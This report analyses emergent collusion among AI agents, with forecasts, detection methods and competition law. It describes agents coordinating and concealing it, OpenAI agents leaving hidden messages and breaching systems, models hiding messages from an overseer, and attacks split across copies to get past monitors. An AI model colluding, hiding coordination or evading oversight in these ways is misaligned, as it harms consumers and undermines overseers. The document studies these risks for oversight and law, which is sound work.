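Such agents are also still uncommon. The French authority found that services that let an AI agent complete a purchase were not yet available in France. According to its press release, *AI agents*, less than 5 per cent of traffic to shopping sites comes from AI agents, a share that could reach 20 to 25 per cent by 2030.

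In procurement, an organisation such as a city council invites bids for a contract, and bidders can collude by dividing the contracts among themselves. Language-model agents may be able to do this without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* describes an earlier experiment in which simulated firms with a memory divided up markets for several goods even though they could not communicate. But any one contract comes up rarely, and authorities watch for bid rigging. Morrison Foerster's review of the third quarter of 2026 lists penalties for it in Japan, Mexico and Brazil, and a conviction by a US jury.

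Trading programs interact more often than any other agents in the table, but outsiders cannot see which algorithms they use, so coordination would be hard to detect.

Agents inside one firm have many ways to communicate and usually less to gain from collusion, but they may still coordinate in unwanted ways. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues simulated workflows in which agents competed for shared resources, passed work down a line or made decisions as a group. The agents frequently coordinated in ways that resembled collusion, without being instructed to. A real firm where this happened would have the records but little reason to publish them.

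### Odds for three firsts

The three events below have no known example so far. The odds are judgements, because there are too few past cases to calculate them.

| Event | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2029 | Most likely setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shows that language-model sellers colluded in a live market | 5% | 30% | Shared pricing software |
| Someone shows that different companies' agents coordinated and concealed it | 15% | 40% | Agents under test at AI laboratories and institutes |
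| A court or authority finds that agents colluded with no human agreement | 1% | 5% | Shared pricing software |

### Language-model sellers in a live market

To count, a case must involve agents of at least two owners that keep prices high by responding to one another, without instructions to do so. Laboratory fleets and workflow agents drop out because they do not compete for customers. For the other five settings, these are rough guesses for an average year up to the end of 2029:

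| Setting | Cases a year | Chance of publication | Known cases a year | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pricing software | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 33% |
| Marketplace sellers with separate agents | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | 27% |
| Shopping and negotiating agents | 0.5 | 8% | 0.04 | 27% |
| Procurement bidding | 0.15 | 10% | 0.015 | 10% |
| Trading | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 3% |

A "case" here means an episode large enough to study, since one marketplace could contain thousands of products with slightly inflated prices. The result depends only on the first two columns multiplied together, so someone who thinks cases are twice as common but half as likely to become public would get the same odds.

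Shared pricing software is the most likely setting to come first because the supplier holds much of the evidence. It is only slightly more likely than the others because many cases would not count as emergent collusion. People may have designed the software to pool private data, or copies of one model may charge the same high price without reacting to one another.

Agents working for separate sellers probably produce more cases, because simulated agents often keep prices high without being instructed to. The chance of publication is only 1 per cent because a researcher would need the instructions given to each seller's agent and evidence that the agents responded to one another. Negotiating agents are rarer, but a written agreement between them would be much easier to prove.

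The guesses add up to 0.15 known cases a year, which gives a 14 per cent chance of a case within one year and 36 per cent within three. If every case took a year to publish, these chances would fall to zero and 26 per cent. The estimates of 5 per cent within one year and 30 per cent within three lie between these results because a price study could take more than a year to publish, but a chat log could become public within weeks.

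### Hidden coordination between companies' agents

The second event occurs when agents run by at least two organisations coordinate against the interests of an operator or the public, and hide it, without any person instructing them to. There is about a 50 per cent chance that the first known case will come from agents being tested at laboratories and government institutes. The chance is about 25 per cent for coding and workflow agents from different firms, 15 per cent for shopping and negotiating agents, and 10 per cent for all other settings.

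Agents under test are the most likely to come first because one has already come close. During UK AISI's tests, an agent left public offers to collaborate on GitHub. Only the institute's own agents built on what it had left, but another organisation's agent could have read the same offers. Agents from two laboratories might also meet this way if both were stuck on the same public benchmark.

Coding agents come second partly because firms already use them widely. Reid and colleagues explain that agents do well in software engineering because a program can check the results and errors surface quickly. Agents from different firms can also work in the same public code repositories, where any of them can leave text for the others. Coding agents come well behind agents under test because they usually have achievable tasks and more safeguards.

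Evidence from Moltbook suggests lower odds of emergent collusion among agents with different owners. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found no evidence of large-scale collaboration that agents on the site had started themselves. Its researchers did use the site's ordinary features to get a response from more than 1,000 agents in over 70 countries in less than a week. That campaign was run by people, but it shows that agents with different owners will act on a stranger's message.

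False alarms are also likely. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that several viral posts about agents wanting to communicate privately appear to have been advertisements for commercial services. Confirming a genuine case would require records from at least two organisations, and one might refuse to share its own.

The odds of 15 and 40 per cent correspond to about 0.17 known cases a year. They are based on two incidents in one month, both within a single organisation, and on the absence of any known case between organisations. Laboratories have had good reason to improve their monitoring since July. Better monitoring should prevent some cases, but it also makes the remaining ones more likely to become known.

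### A legal finding with no human agreement

Shared pricing software is the most likely source of a legal finding, at about 45 per cent. Marketplace sellers and procurement bidding follow at 20 per cent each, with all other settings combined at 15 per cent.

Authorities already know how to investigate shared software. Morrison Foerster reports that a senior US antitrust official told companies in the third quarter of 2026 to know what data their pricing tools use and where the outputs go. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* describes an investigation the CMA began in March 2026 into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar.

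However, these cases usually rest on human decisions, such as an agreement to provide data, which this forecast excludes. It therefore gives shared software a probability of only 45 per cent, although shared software accounts for most of the well-known investigations so far.

Emergent collusion is also less likely to produce a whistleblower. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones, and leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Both depend on someone knowing about the misconduct, and perhaps nobody does if the agents began colluding on their own.

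The overall odds are low mainly because a finding takes time. There is only about a 30 per cent chance that anyone will have shown collusion between language-model sellers by the end of 2029, and some claims against RealPage were still unresolved four years after the first lawsuits. Simpler pricing algorithms could also lead to a finding, but courts generally look for some contact or agreement between firms.

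The CMA can use a market investigation to deal with coordination without proving that the firms reached a common understanding, so a finding might come from an authority before a court. New laws could make coordination cases easier to bring, but they face legal challenges. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court has blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting.

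### How earlier forecasts have fared

The CMA made one of the clearest earlier forecasts in a 2018 paper that compared three ways pricing algorithms might produce coordination without an explicit agreement. Competitors could use the same algorithm or pool of data, algorithms could react to one another in predictable ways, or advanced algorithms could learn to coordinate by themselves. The CMA judged the first to be the most immediate risk because firms only had to adopt the same pricing model, while the other two depended on algorithms becoming advanced and widespread enough.

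Legal cases have fitted that order well. The first lawsuits against RealPage came four years later, and the hotel investigation also concerns a shared tool. But these cases are weak evidence of when emergent collusion will appear. The German petrol study suggests that the second or third kind may have started in 2017, before the CMA published its forecast.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, gave two main examples of AI collusion, markets and steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. It did not rank settings or give dates. One experiment it describes provides some evidence for steganography. When researchers told GPT-4 to hide messages from an equally capable overseer, it succeeded 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5.

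The first serious case fitted neither example. OpenAI's agents were not competing in a market, and they did not need steganography because nobody was closely monitoring their messages. Hammond and colleagues also described multi-agent systems as rare and often highly controlled, but by July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once.

They were right about the mechanism, however, warning that agents with complementary interests could collude, that agents could combine to get past safeguards, and that safety methods which rely on agents not cooperating might fail. Anderson goes further, writing of the recent incidents that "None of this was unanticipated". That is a fair description of the general danger, but a laboratory that had prepared for the report's two examples of collusion could still have overlooked its own software store.

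Regulators' warnings have been less specific. *The Future of Agentic AI*, by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators, calls the risk of algorithmic collusion, intended or not, "significant". The warning is hard to score as a forecast because it doesn't include a setting or a date.

Public forecasting sites do not appear to have had a question directly about collusion between agents. The closest, Manifold's *By what date will encoded reasoning via steganography be demonstrated*, concerns a single leading model that hides its reasoning inside unrelated text. Traders put the chance at 35 per cent by January 2027 and 52 per cent by January 2030. They had bet very little, and only in play money, so these odds are weak evidence.

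A stranger question attracted far more interest. According to Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28*, 1,372 traders exchanged $663,000 over whether an AI agent from Moltbook would sue a person by the end of February 2026. A large market can form around agents' behaviour, but this one would have provided almost no evidence of whether agents coordinate.

### The case for a different order

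The forecast's weakest claim is that shared pricing software will provide the first example of colluding sellers. Negotiating agents could easily provide one sooner, because one exchange of messages can prove an agreement, whereas proving tacit collusion takes months of price data. Models have already proposed price-fixing in several simulations, and a company could run a similar trial with real goods and competing owners. Anthropic's Project Deal used real goods, and Anthropic published the results within months.

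Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone runs such a trial with competing sellers, and a 50 per cent chance that it reveals emergent collusion. This would add an expected 0.05 known cases a year. Negotiating agents' chance of coming first would then be 45 per cent, and shared software's would drop to 25 per cent. The original order holds only if such trials remain unlikely, or if the agents in them collude less than they do in simulations.

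Marketplace sellers could also become the most likely to come first. If a large marketplace gave researchers its sellers' prices and their agents' instructions, the chance of each case being published might rise from 1 to 5 per cent. Marketplace sellers would then have a 65 per cent chance of coming first, even though their agents would be colluding no more often than before.

Hidden coordination between companies and collusion between sellers are almost equally likely to come to light first, with 0.17 and 0.15 known cases a year respectively. If price cases take a year to publish, the chance that hidden coordination comes first rises to about 60 per cent. But if a marketplace opened its records and publication were quick, collusion between sellers would have about a 65 per cent chance of coming first.

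## What would show early that agents are coordinating?

How soon anyone discovers collusion depends partly on which signs they look for. Some are visible before a developer releases an agent or in how an operator sets it up, while others appear only once the agents are running.

The signs in this list are either warnings or confirming signs, and all of them have innocent explanations. A warning can appear before coordination has done much harm. A confirming sign appears only after agents have begun to coordinate, and it helps an investigator decide whether a suspicion is justified.

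| Sign | When it is visible | Use | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent punishes a rival's price cut | Before release | Warning | Competitors also respond to price cuts, but less strongly |
| Copies of an agent use a private channel at others' expense | Before release | Warning | More communication helps them work |
| Competitors use the same model | Set-up | Warning | It is a popular model |
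| Separate agents can write to the same storage | Set-up | Warning | Their work requires it |
| Agents have tasks that they cannot complete | Set-up | Warning | Nobody checked the tasks |
| Unexplained traffic passes between agents | Operation | Warning | Faulty software |
| Prices stop following costs | Operation | Confirming | Long supply contracts |
| Prices vary less than before | Operation | Confirming | Costs and demand are stable |
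| A seller passes up profit by not charging less | Operation | Confirming | Badly tuned software |

### Testing several copies before release

A developer that tests agents one at a time won't learn how they treat copies of themselves. A more informative test for a pricing agent is to run Tran and Yu's forced price cut with a copy of the agent as the rival.

Some response to a price cut is normal. Suppose both copies charge 1.81 and the tester forces one down to 1.63. A rival maximizing only its current profit would lower its own price by about 5 to 8 cents. The warning sign is a larger response that makes the original cut unprofitable.

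The tester should try price cuts of several sizes. Against one group of trained agents, cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even though the rival matched them, but cuts of 20 per cent lost money. The tester should also record prices, since an agent can overcharge customers without punishing rivals.

An auditor could instead map how a simple pricing program would respond to every combination of prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) uses 1,800 pairs of trained programs to explore whether such maps can reveal collusion without demand data. Mapping a language model's responses would be much harder, because they can depend on anything in its instructions or notes.

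### Risky set-ups

Before starting any agents, an operator can check the set-up for signs that they might coordinate, by listing every place where one agent could leave text for another and looking for tasks that no model has ever completed. Both were present at OpenAI before its agents built their message boards.

These signs show where to look, but they are weak evidence that anything is wrong. Harrington and Imhof make this point about human cartels in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*. A market with two firms, identical products and stable demand is ideal for collusion, yet probably only a small fraction of such markets contain a cartel.

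### Traffic between agents

Unexplained traffic between agents is a useful warning because an operator can notice it without understanding the messages. Agents with separate tasks should have little reason to exchange data.

Warnings from agents' traffic can still come late. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another messages for about seven weeks before their traffic caused an outage. The outage prompted an investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Monitoring traffic also can't detect coordination that happens only through agents' posted prices.

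### Price screens

Competing sellers usually change their prices when their costs change. Members of a cartel first have to agree on each change, so they tend to change prices less often. Harrington and Chen (2004) modelled a cartel that also wants to avoid making buyers suspicious. In their model, the cartel raises its price gradually and at first hardly responds to costs. Later it responds, but much less than competing sellers would.

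A common screen for this pattern uses the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the price ÷ average price

The standard deviation measures how far prices typically are from their average. Collusion tends to lower the standard deviation and raise the average, so the ratio falls for both reasons. Harrington and Imhof give the example of a cartel in frozen perch:

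| | During the cartel | After the cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 3.544 | 2.970 |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.078 | 0.283 |
| Coefficient of variation, price | 0.022 | 0.095 |
| Coefficient of variation, cost | 0.158 | 0.221 |

Prices varied 77 per cent less during the cartel, relative to their average, while costs varied only 29 per cent less. Steadier costs therefore cannot explain most of the fall in price variation.

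In procurement, investigators can look at the gaps between bids. When firms rig a tender, the other firms bid too high so that the chosen firm wins. In one case that Harrington and Imhof describe, the gap between the two lowest bids was six to ten times as large as the gaps between neighbouring losing bids. They also report that machine-learning programs using such patterns correctly classified 84 per cent of 584 Swiss tenders as collusive or competitive.

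Screens have led to convictions. In South Africa, a screen of the cement market gave the authorities grounds for a raid, and cartel members then came forward in return for leniency.

But these patterns come from human cartels, and AI agents may not reproduce them. Agents that respond to each other within minutes don't need a meeting to change a price, so they could keep prices high and still follow every change in cost. The resetting rules that Musolff studied on Amazon even make prices vary more. A screen for unusually stable prices would miss a price that falls steadily from 30 to 20 dollars and then jumps back, because its coefficient of variation is about 0.12, higher than in the perch market after the cartel ended.

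### Regret audits

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose measuring how much more a seller would have earned by pricing differently. An auditor goes through the seller's past prices and considers every rule for replacing them, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66". The seller's regret is the average gain per round from the best rule:

regret = highest average of (profit with replaced prices − actual profit)

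The calculation keeps competitors' prices as they were, so it leaves out any retaliation for a price cut. A seller that avoids price cuts for fear of retaliation therefore has positive regret. A seller that competes well already charges close to the best price, so its regret should approach zero as it learns.

Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and chooses the better deal, or buys nothing. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding sellers might charge 0.60 and 0.66. At 0.60, the first seller serves 34 per cent of buyers and earns 0.171 per buyer. At 0.52, it would have served 42 per cent and earned 0.177. The difference, about 0.006 per buyer, is the seller's regret and equals nearly 4 per cent of its profit.

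The auditor has to estimate how many buyers the seller would have served at 0.52. The original method requires the seller's program to try every price occasionally, which gives the auditor sales figures for the estimate. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, it uses the highest regret consistent with the data.

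Unknown costs are a bigger problem. If the first seller's cost were 0.26 instead of 0.10, then 0.60 would be its best price against a rival charging 0.66, and its regret would be zero. An auditor who cannot rule out that cost has to pass the seller. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that Q-learning programs with high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but could pass when the range of possible costs was wide.

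A regret audit can catch some conduct that involves no threats. In the earlier example of high prices without threats, seller A charged just below 1, while seller B priced at random and earned about 0.37 a round. B would fail the audit because it could have earned almost 1 a round by always charging slightly less than A.

Like a high price, high regret does not prove collusion, because a badly tuned program can also miss profitable price cuts.

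### Agents that share a task

Agents that work together inside an organisation have no market price to check. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, instead compare the group's result with the best result it could have achieved. In their simulations, agents scheduled meetings, divided up software jobs or arranged hospital transfers. The two main measures are:

- loss = best joint score − actual joint score
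- coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected colluders

An agent's regret here is how much higher it could have scored by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. Suppose the best plan scores 100 and the agents score 88. The 12-point loss might only reflect poor planning. But if the suspected colluders could each have gained 1 point and the other agents 5 points each, the coalition advantage is 5 − 1 = 4, which suggests the outcome favoured the suspects.

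Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. The pair's advantage rose with 11 models. A language model also rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and the rating rose by a point or more for only two models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have such a channel. That conclusion is too strong, because about half the models would show some increase by chance even if the channel had no effect. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which could have helped them without any collusion.

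When the pair had instructions to maximise their combined score, both measures rose for 15 of the 19 models. Even then, the models whose messages looked most collusive did not gain the largest advantage. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but choose actions that don't carry out the plan. Sometimes the agents lacked the power to carry it out. In the hospital simulation, groups succeeded more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared resources.

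In Tran and Yu's tests, most of the pricing agents that wrote about price wars never started one. A written plan is still a useful warning, but an investigator has to check what the agents did next.

The Colosseum method also requires the auditor to know the best possible result and which agents to suspect, but in most real work an operator would know neither.

### Honest reasoning, high prices

Monitoring the reasoning that agents write down can catch conduct like the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI estimates that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. It is less reliable for catching collusion on prices, because a plan that keeps prices high can look like ordinary business sense.

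Lee and Park tested nine models in simulated markets with two or three sellers. They compared the causes and effects that agents described in their reasoning with those that statistical tests found in the market data. A score of 1 means that the two matched completely. These are the results for the three most collusive models when there were two sellers:

| Model | Accuracy of reasoning | Profit gain share |
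|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 37% |

GPT-5 had the most accurate reasoning of the nine models and still kept prices well above the competitive level. Accuracy and collusion were not significantly related across the nine models.

A monitor that looks for deception can miss collusion because an agent can describe a collusive pricing strategy honestly. An agent might write that it watches its competitor's price and avoids price cuts because the competitor would match them. This may be true, and avoiding price cuts for this reason keeps prices high.

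Lee and Park's results support their conclusion that monitoring reasoning is not enough on its own, but monitoring could still catch some coordination. The Claude models openly described cooperative plans and priced accordingly, so a monitor that looked for such plans could have flagged them.

The comparison of agents' stated intentions with their prices is also crude. It counts a price as cooperative only if that price is clearly above the competitor's previous one, so it would count two sellers as neutral if both stayed at the monopoly price.

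### What one agent's record cannot show

Even a complete record of one agent's behavior can contain no evidence of coordination. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this with auctions in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller receives 0.67 on average if the bids are independent, but only 0.50 if they are always identical. Each bidder's own bids follow the same distribution in both cases, so no test of a single bidder can tell the two cases apart, however much data it uses.

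Xu and colleagues had 60 language-model agents bid in simulated auctions, with three agents on each of 20 models. After removing the effect of information that all bidders could see, they still found a correlation of 0.053 between the bids of agents on the same model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for agents on different models was practically zero.

The effect is small, and it is not collusion if neither agent responds to the other. Honest bidders' bids also tend to move together in real auctions, so comparing pairs of bidders produces false alarms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes distinguishing coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI.

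Agents' messages may not reveal coordination either. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) examined simulations in which agents colluded without being told to. In one simulation, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The researchers therefore used probes, small programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and combined the results for the whole group. In tests where some agents were told to collude, the best methods separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

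These results probably overstate how well probes would detect emergent collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instruction to collude but refused. The published probe could not distinguish them from the colluders, so it was mainly detecting the instruction, which is absent in emergent collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe on agents that chose freely whether to collude. It did better than guessing, but when they set it to flag only 1 per cent of honest groups, it caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude. They cite an experiment by Makins and co-authors in which an attack split across several copies of a model got past monitors that checked each copy separately, unless the defender knew which copies were connected.

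### Why most alarms would be false

If collusion is rare, even a fairly accurate screen will mostly flag honest markets. Suppose 2 per cent of 1,000 markets are colluding, and a screen catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest:

| | Colluding | Not colluding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

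Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 per cent, are correct. If a screen had the Swiss study's 84 per cent accuracy for both kinds of market, only about 10 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The set-up signs can narrow the search. Suppose an investigator screens only markets with few sellers that use the same model, and 10 per cent of these are colluding. In 1,000 such markets, the original screen would produce 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

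The investigator could also run a second test, with the same error rates, on the 114 flagged markets. About 13 colluding and 10 honest markets would still be flagged, so 57 per cent of the alarms would be correct. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A long supply contract could fool two price screens in the same way, but it would not affect a search of the agents' messages or a test with a forced price cut.

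## What does the law reach when no human agreed?

Competition law in the US and Europe mainly prohibits agreements between competitors. If agents keep prices high without any person agreeing to it, customers pay more but often have no legal claim.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The EU equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits both agreements between firms and "concerted practices". These are looser forms of coordination, such as competitors telling each other their planned prices and then setting prices with that knowledge. The main UK prohibition also depends on an agreement or concerted practice.

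US courts accept that an agreement can be tacit, meaning that the parties committed themselves without saying so. Economists use "tacit collusion" more broadly, to include sellers that made no such commitment, and their conduct is usually lawful. A US appeals court explained in August 2025 that sellers that watch their competitors and make similar decisions do not violate Section 1 unless they agreed to act that way (*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, FindLaw).

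Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and each would match any price cut. An owner who notices this and leaves the price alone has made a sensible, independent decision. To prohibit it, a court would have to tell the owner what to charge or order the owner to ignore the other station's prices, which sellers need to watch in order to compete.

| Situation | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
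| People use software to run a cartel | Illegal, possibly a crime | Illegal |
| Rivals share one supplier's software | Depends on what they understood and whose data it uses | Depends on similar facts |
| Separate agents settle on high prices | Usually lawful | Usually lawful, with some exceptions |
| Separate agents propose prices to each other | Untested | Untested |

### People use software to run a cartel

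In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. This was an ordinary cartel, and the software only made it easier to maintain. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that no US court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, because a case involving them ended in a plea deal in 2015.

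Prosecutors do not expect AI to change much here. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argued that people are responsible if they knowingly use a system to do what they could not lawfully do directly. A manager who tells an agent to reach a deal with a competitor's agent is therefore in much the same legal position as one who phones the competitor to make the deal. Neither case is emergent, because a person wanted the collusion.

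### Rivals share one supplier's software

The *Gibson* case concerned competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used pricing software from Cendyn. The hotels adopted it one by one over about ten years. According to the complaint, Cendyn claimed in its marketing that customers accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations.

The hotel guests lost their lawsuit. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and they had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations. Without such an agreement, the court saw the hotels as independent buyers of advice, much as if they had all hired the same market research firm. An agreement among them to follow the software's prices would "undoubtedly" have been illegal.

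The American Antitrust Institute, which asked the court to reconsider, emphasises that the software used the hotels' non-public data. But software can use each hotel's data to advise only that hotel, which weakens competition much less than pooling the data does.

Pooling was central to the similar case against Atlantic City hotels, which another appeals court revived in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, that court relied on allegations that the hotels gave current, private data to a common platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed the platform's recommendations at a very high rate. The two rulings are therefore compatible, even though hotels won only one of them.

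US antitrust agencies have argued for a broader rule. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes it, a proposal to act together can lead to a violation if competitors accept it through their conduct, for example by signing up with the same software supplier. The Justice Department made this argument in the *Gibson* appeal, but the guests lost.

Glad thinks a language model could play the supplier's role. Two competing manufacturers might give the same model confidential sales figures and ask it what to charge. Glad says most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so one firm's figures could influence the advice the other receives. If both firms know this, they may have a collusive arrangement. Glad presented this as a question for companies to consider, not as a theory on which he would bring charges. Providers' terms for business customers often rule out such training, which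 would make a case harder to prove.

### New state laws on shared algorithms

California's *AB 325*, which took effect in 2026, makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price.

According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the definition covers any method that at least two people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. It is not limited to private data, so it might cover two shops whose agents run on the same model and read each other's listed prices.

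The law probably does not reach emergent tacit collusion, because when agents settle on high prices by themselves, no people have conspired or coerced one another. It is less clear whether the law reaches threats of a price war, like those Claude Opus 4.8 made in the vending-machine simulation. A court would have to decide whether such a threat is coercion and whether the agent's owner is responsible for it.

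California's lawmakers considered going further. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, reports that the bill would originally have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data. Lawmakers dropped the ban, apparently because they worried that a broad law could hold back innovation.

The most important change may be procedural. Federal courts generally expect a complaint to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers. Under AB 325, a complaint under California law only has to make a conspiracy plausible, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. If a case gets past this stage, the plaintiffs can get access to the sellers' records, which might include their agents' instructions and messages.

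*AB 325 and SB 763* (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith) notes that New York's law covers only residential rents. The law targets software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. Landlords can violate it by knowingly or recklessly following the recommendations, so proof of an agreement between them matters less than in California. A federal court has blocked part of the law.

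### Separate agents settle on high prices

If competing shops choose their agents separately and the agents keep prices high only by watching one another, Section 1 and Article 101 normally do not apply. The EU's Article 102 does not require an agreement. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold together.

In guidelines issued on 3 September, the European Commission (2026) explains that tacit coordination alone can create this "collective dominance". The firms must be able to settle on common terms and see whether the others keep to them, and they must expect a response that makes undercutting unprofitable. Competitors and customers must also be too weak to disrupt the arrangement.

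The Commission expects algorithms to make some of these conditions easier to meet. Software from a platform or another third party may help dissimilar firms coordinate, and AI can make competitors' conduct easier to observe. Authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but the Commission thinks the spread of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

Language-model agents may still fall outside the rule. Investigators must show that a response to a price cut was a credible prospect, though not that anyone threatened or punished one. In several experiments, agents barely reacted when a competitor undercut them. An authority could find high prices in such a market and still be unable to establish collective dominance.

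Dominance is also lawful unless the firms abuse it. The guidelines deal with conduct that can exclude competitors, so high prices alone would not be enough. They would fit better if established sellers' agents all cut prices to drive out a newcomer. The Commission does not usually have to prove intent, but it does for one form of predatory pricing, and proving it could be a problem if only the agents planned the price cuts.

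EU law in this area is largely untested. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission has several ongoing investigations into algorithmic pricing but has not yet found an infringement. In the UK, the CMA could open a market investigation, which requires no agreement.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, is less worried for now. Its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) reports an online retailer's warning that price-optimising software could keep prices aligned even if nobody intends to collude. Companies responding to the authority's consultation thought the risk would arise only if agents came to set sellers' prices and negotiate for buyers. Sellers would be more likely to coordinate tacitly if they used only a few different agents.

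The authority concludes that algorithmic cartels are not currently a realistic prospect, because agents do not yet have real autonomy to negotiate or make purchases for buyers. This is a good reason not to expect collusion between shopping agents in France soon. It is a much weaker reason to doubt collusion between sellers' agents, which can keep prices high without negotiating with anyone. The authority recommends making full use of existing law, then turning to guidelines and similar measures if agents create new problems. It wants any new legislation to come from the EU.

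### Separate agents propose prices to each other

Messages between agents come closer to what competition law prohibits. GPT-5.6 Sol and its vending-machine competitors agreed on a minimum price by message. If three managers had exchanged the same messages, they would have fixed prices. Sol then undercut the agreed price, but that would not have been a defence. Glad noted in a September speech, which Morrison Foerster summarises, that competitors can fix a price by agreement even if they do not always keep to it.

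It is harder to say whether the agents' owners agreed to anything. Glad accepts that Section 1 requires a "meeting of the minds", and looks for intent in a person's decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. An owner who read the messages and left the agent running would have little defence. The liability of an owner who never saw them is much less certain, particularly in a criminal case.

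Courts could treat the agent like an employee. Companies generally answer for employees who fix prices as part of their job, even if senior managers did not know. Courts could instead treat the agent like an outside contractor. In *VM Remonts*, a 2016 case about rigged bids in Latvia, the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm is not automatically responsible for a contractor's collusion. The firm is responsible if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the collusion and intended to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

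An owner would therefore have a better defence if courts treated the agent as an independent contractor. But that defence is getting weaker, because developers and testers have published several examples of agents proposing price-fixing without being told to. A business that lets its pricing agent write freely to competitors would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen such a proposal.

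An agent might also receive a proposal and, without replying, raise its price to the suggested figure. The US agencies' argument that conduct can count as acceptance would fit this case well, if a court adopted it and held the owner responsible for the agent's actions.

### Should owners be liable for emergent collusion?

The case for liability is that owners profit from the high prices and control the agents' instructions. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, a few lines in the instructions had a large effect on prices. If owners are not liable, they have little reason to look for such effects.

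Suppose collusion brings a shop an extra $50,000 a year, and finding and correcting it would cost $2,000. Before any penalty, the shop is $52,000 better off doing nothing. If authorities catch one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed $520,000 before the shop would save money by correcting the problem. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to exceed $5.2 million, which many small sellers could not pay. Liability would therefore have little effect on such sellers unless detection improved.

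The main argument against liability is that owners may not know how to comply. Instructions not to collude worked in one simulation and failed in another. An agent that ignored competitors' prices would be bad at competing, and authorities could easily mistake badly tuned software for collusion. Small businesses might then stop using pricing software, which the CMA notes can lower costs and help new firms enter a market.

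A narrower rule would make owners answer only for what their instructions predictably cause, but that is hard to judge when the wording looks harmless. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes a simulation in which two firms, both using Google's Gemini, decided how much of two products to make. The firms had partly specialised by the fifth round when instructed to dominate the competition, but when instructed to be efficient they split the market after two rounds, with each dominating one product.

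The evidence is weak, since each version ran for only ten rounds and firms can specialise for good reasons. If the result holds up, it supports both sides of the debate, because the owner's instructions led to the market split, but few owners would have predicted that "efficiency" was the riskier word.

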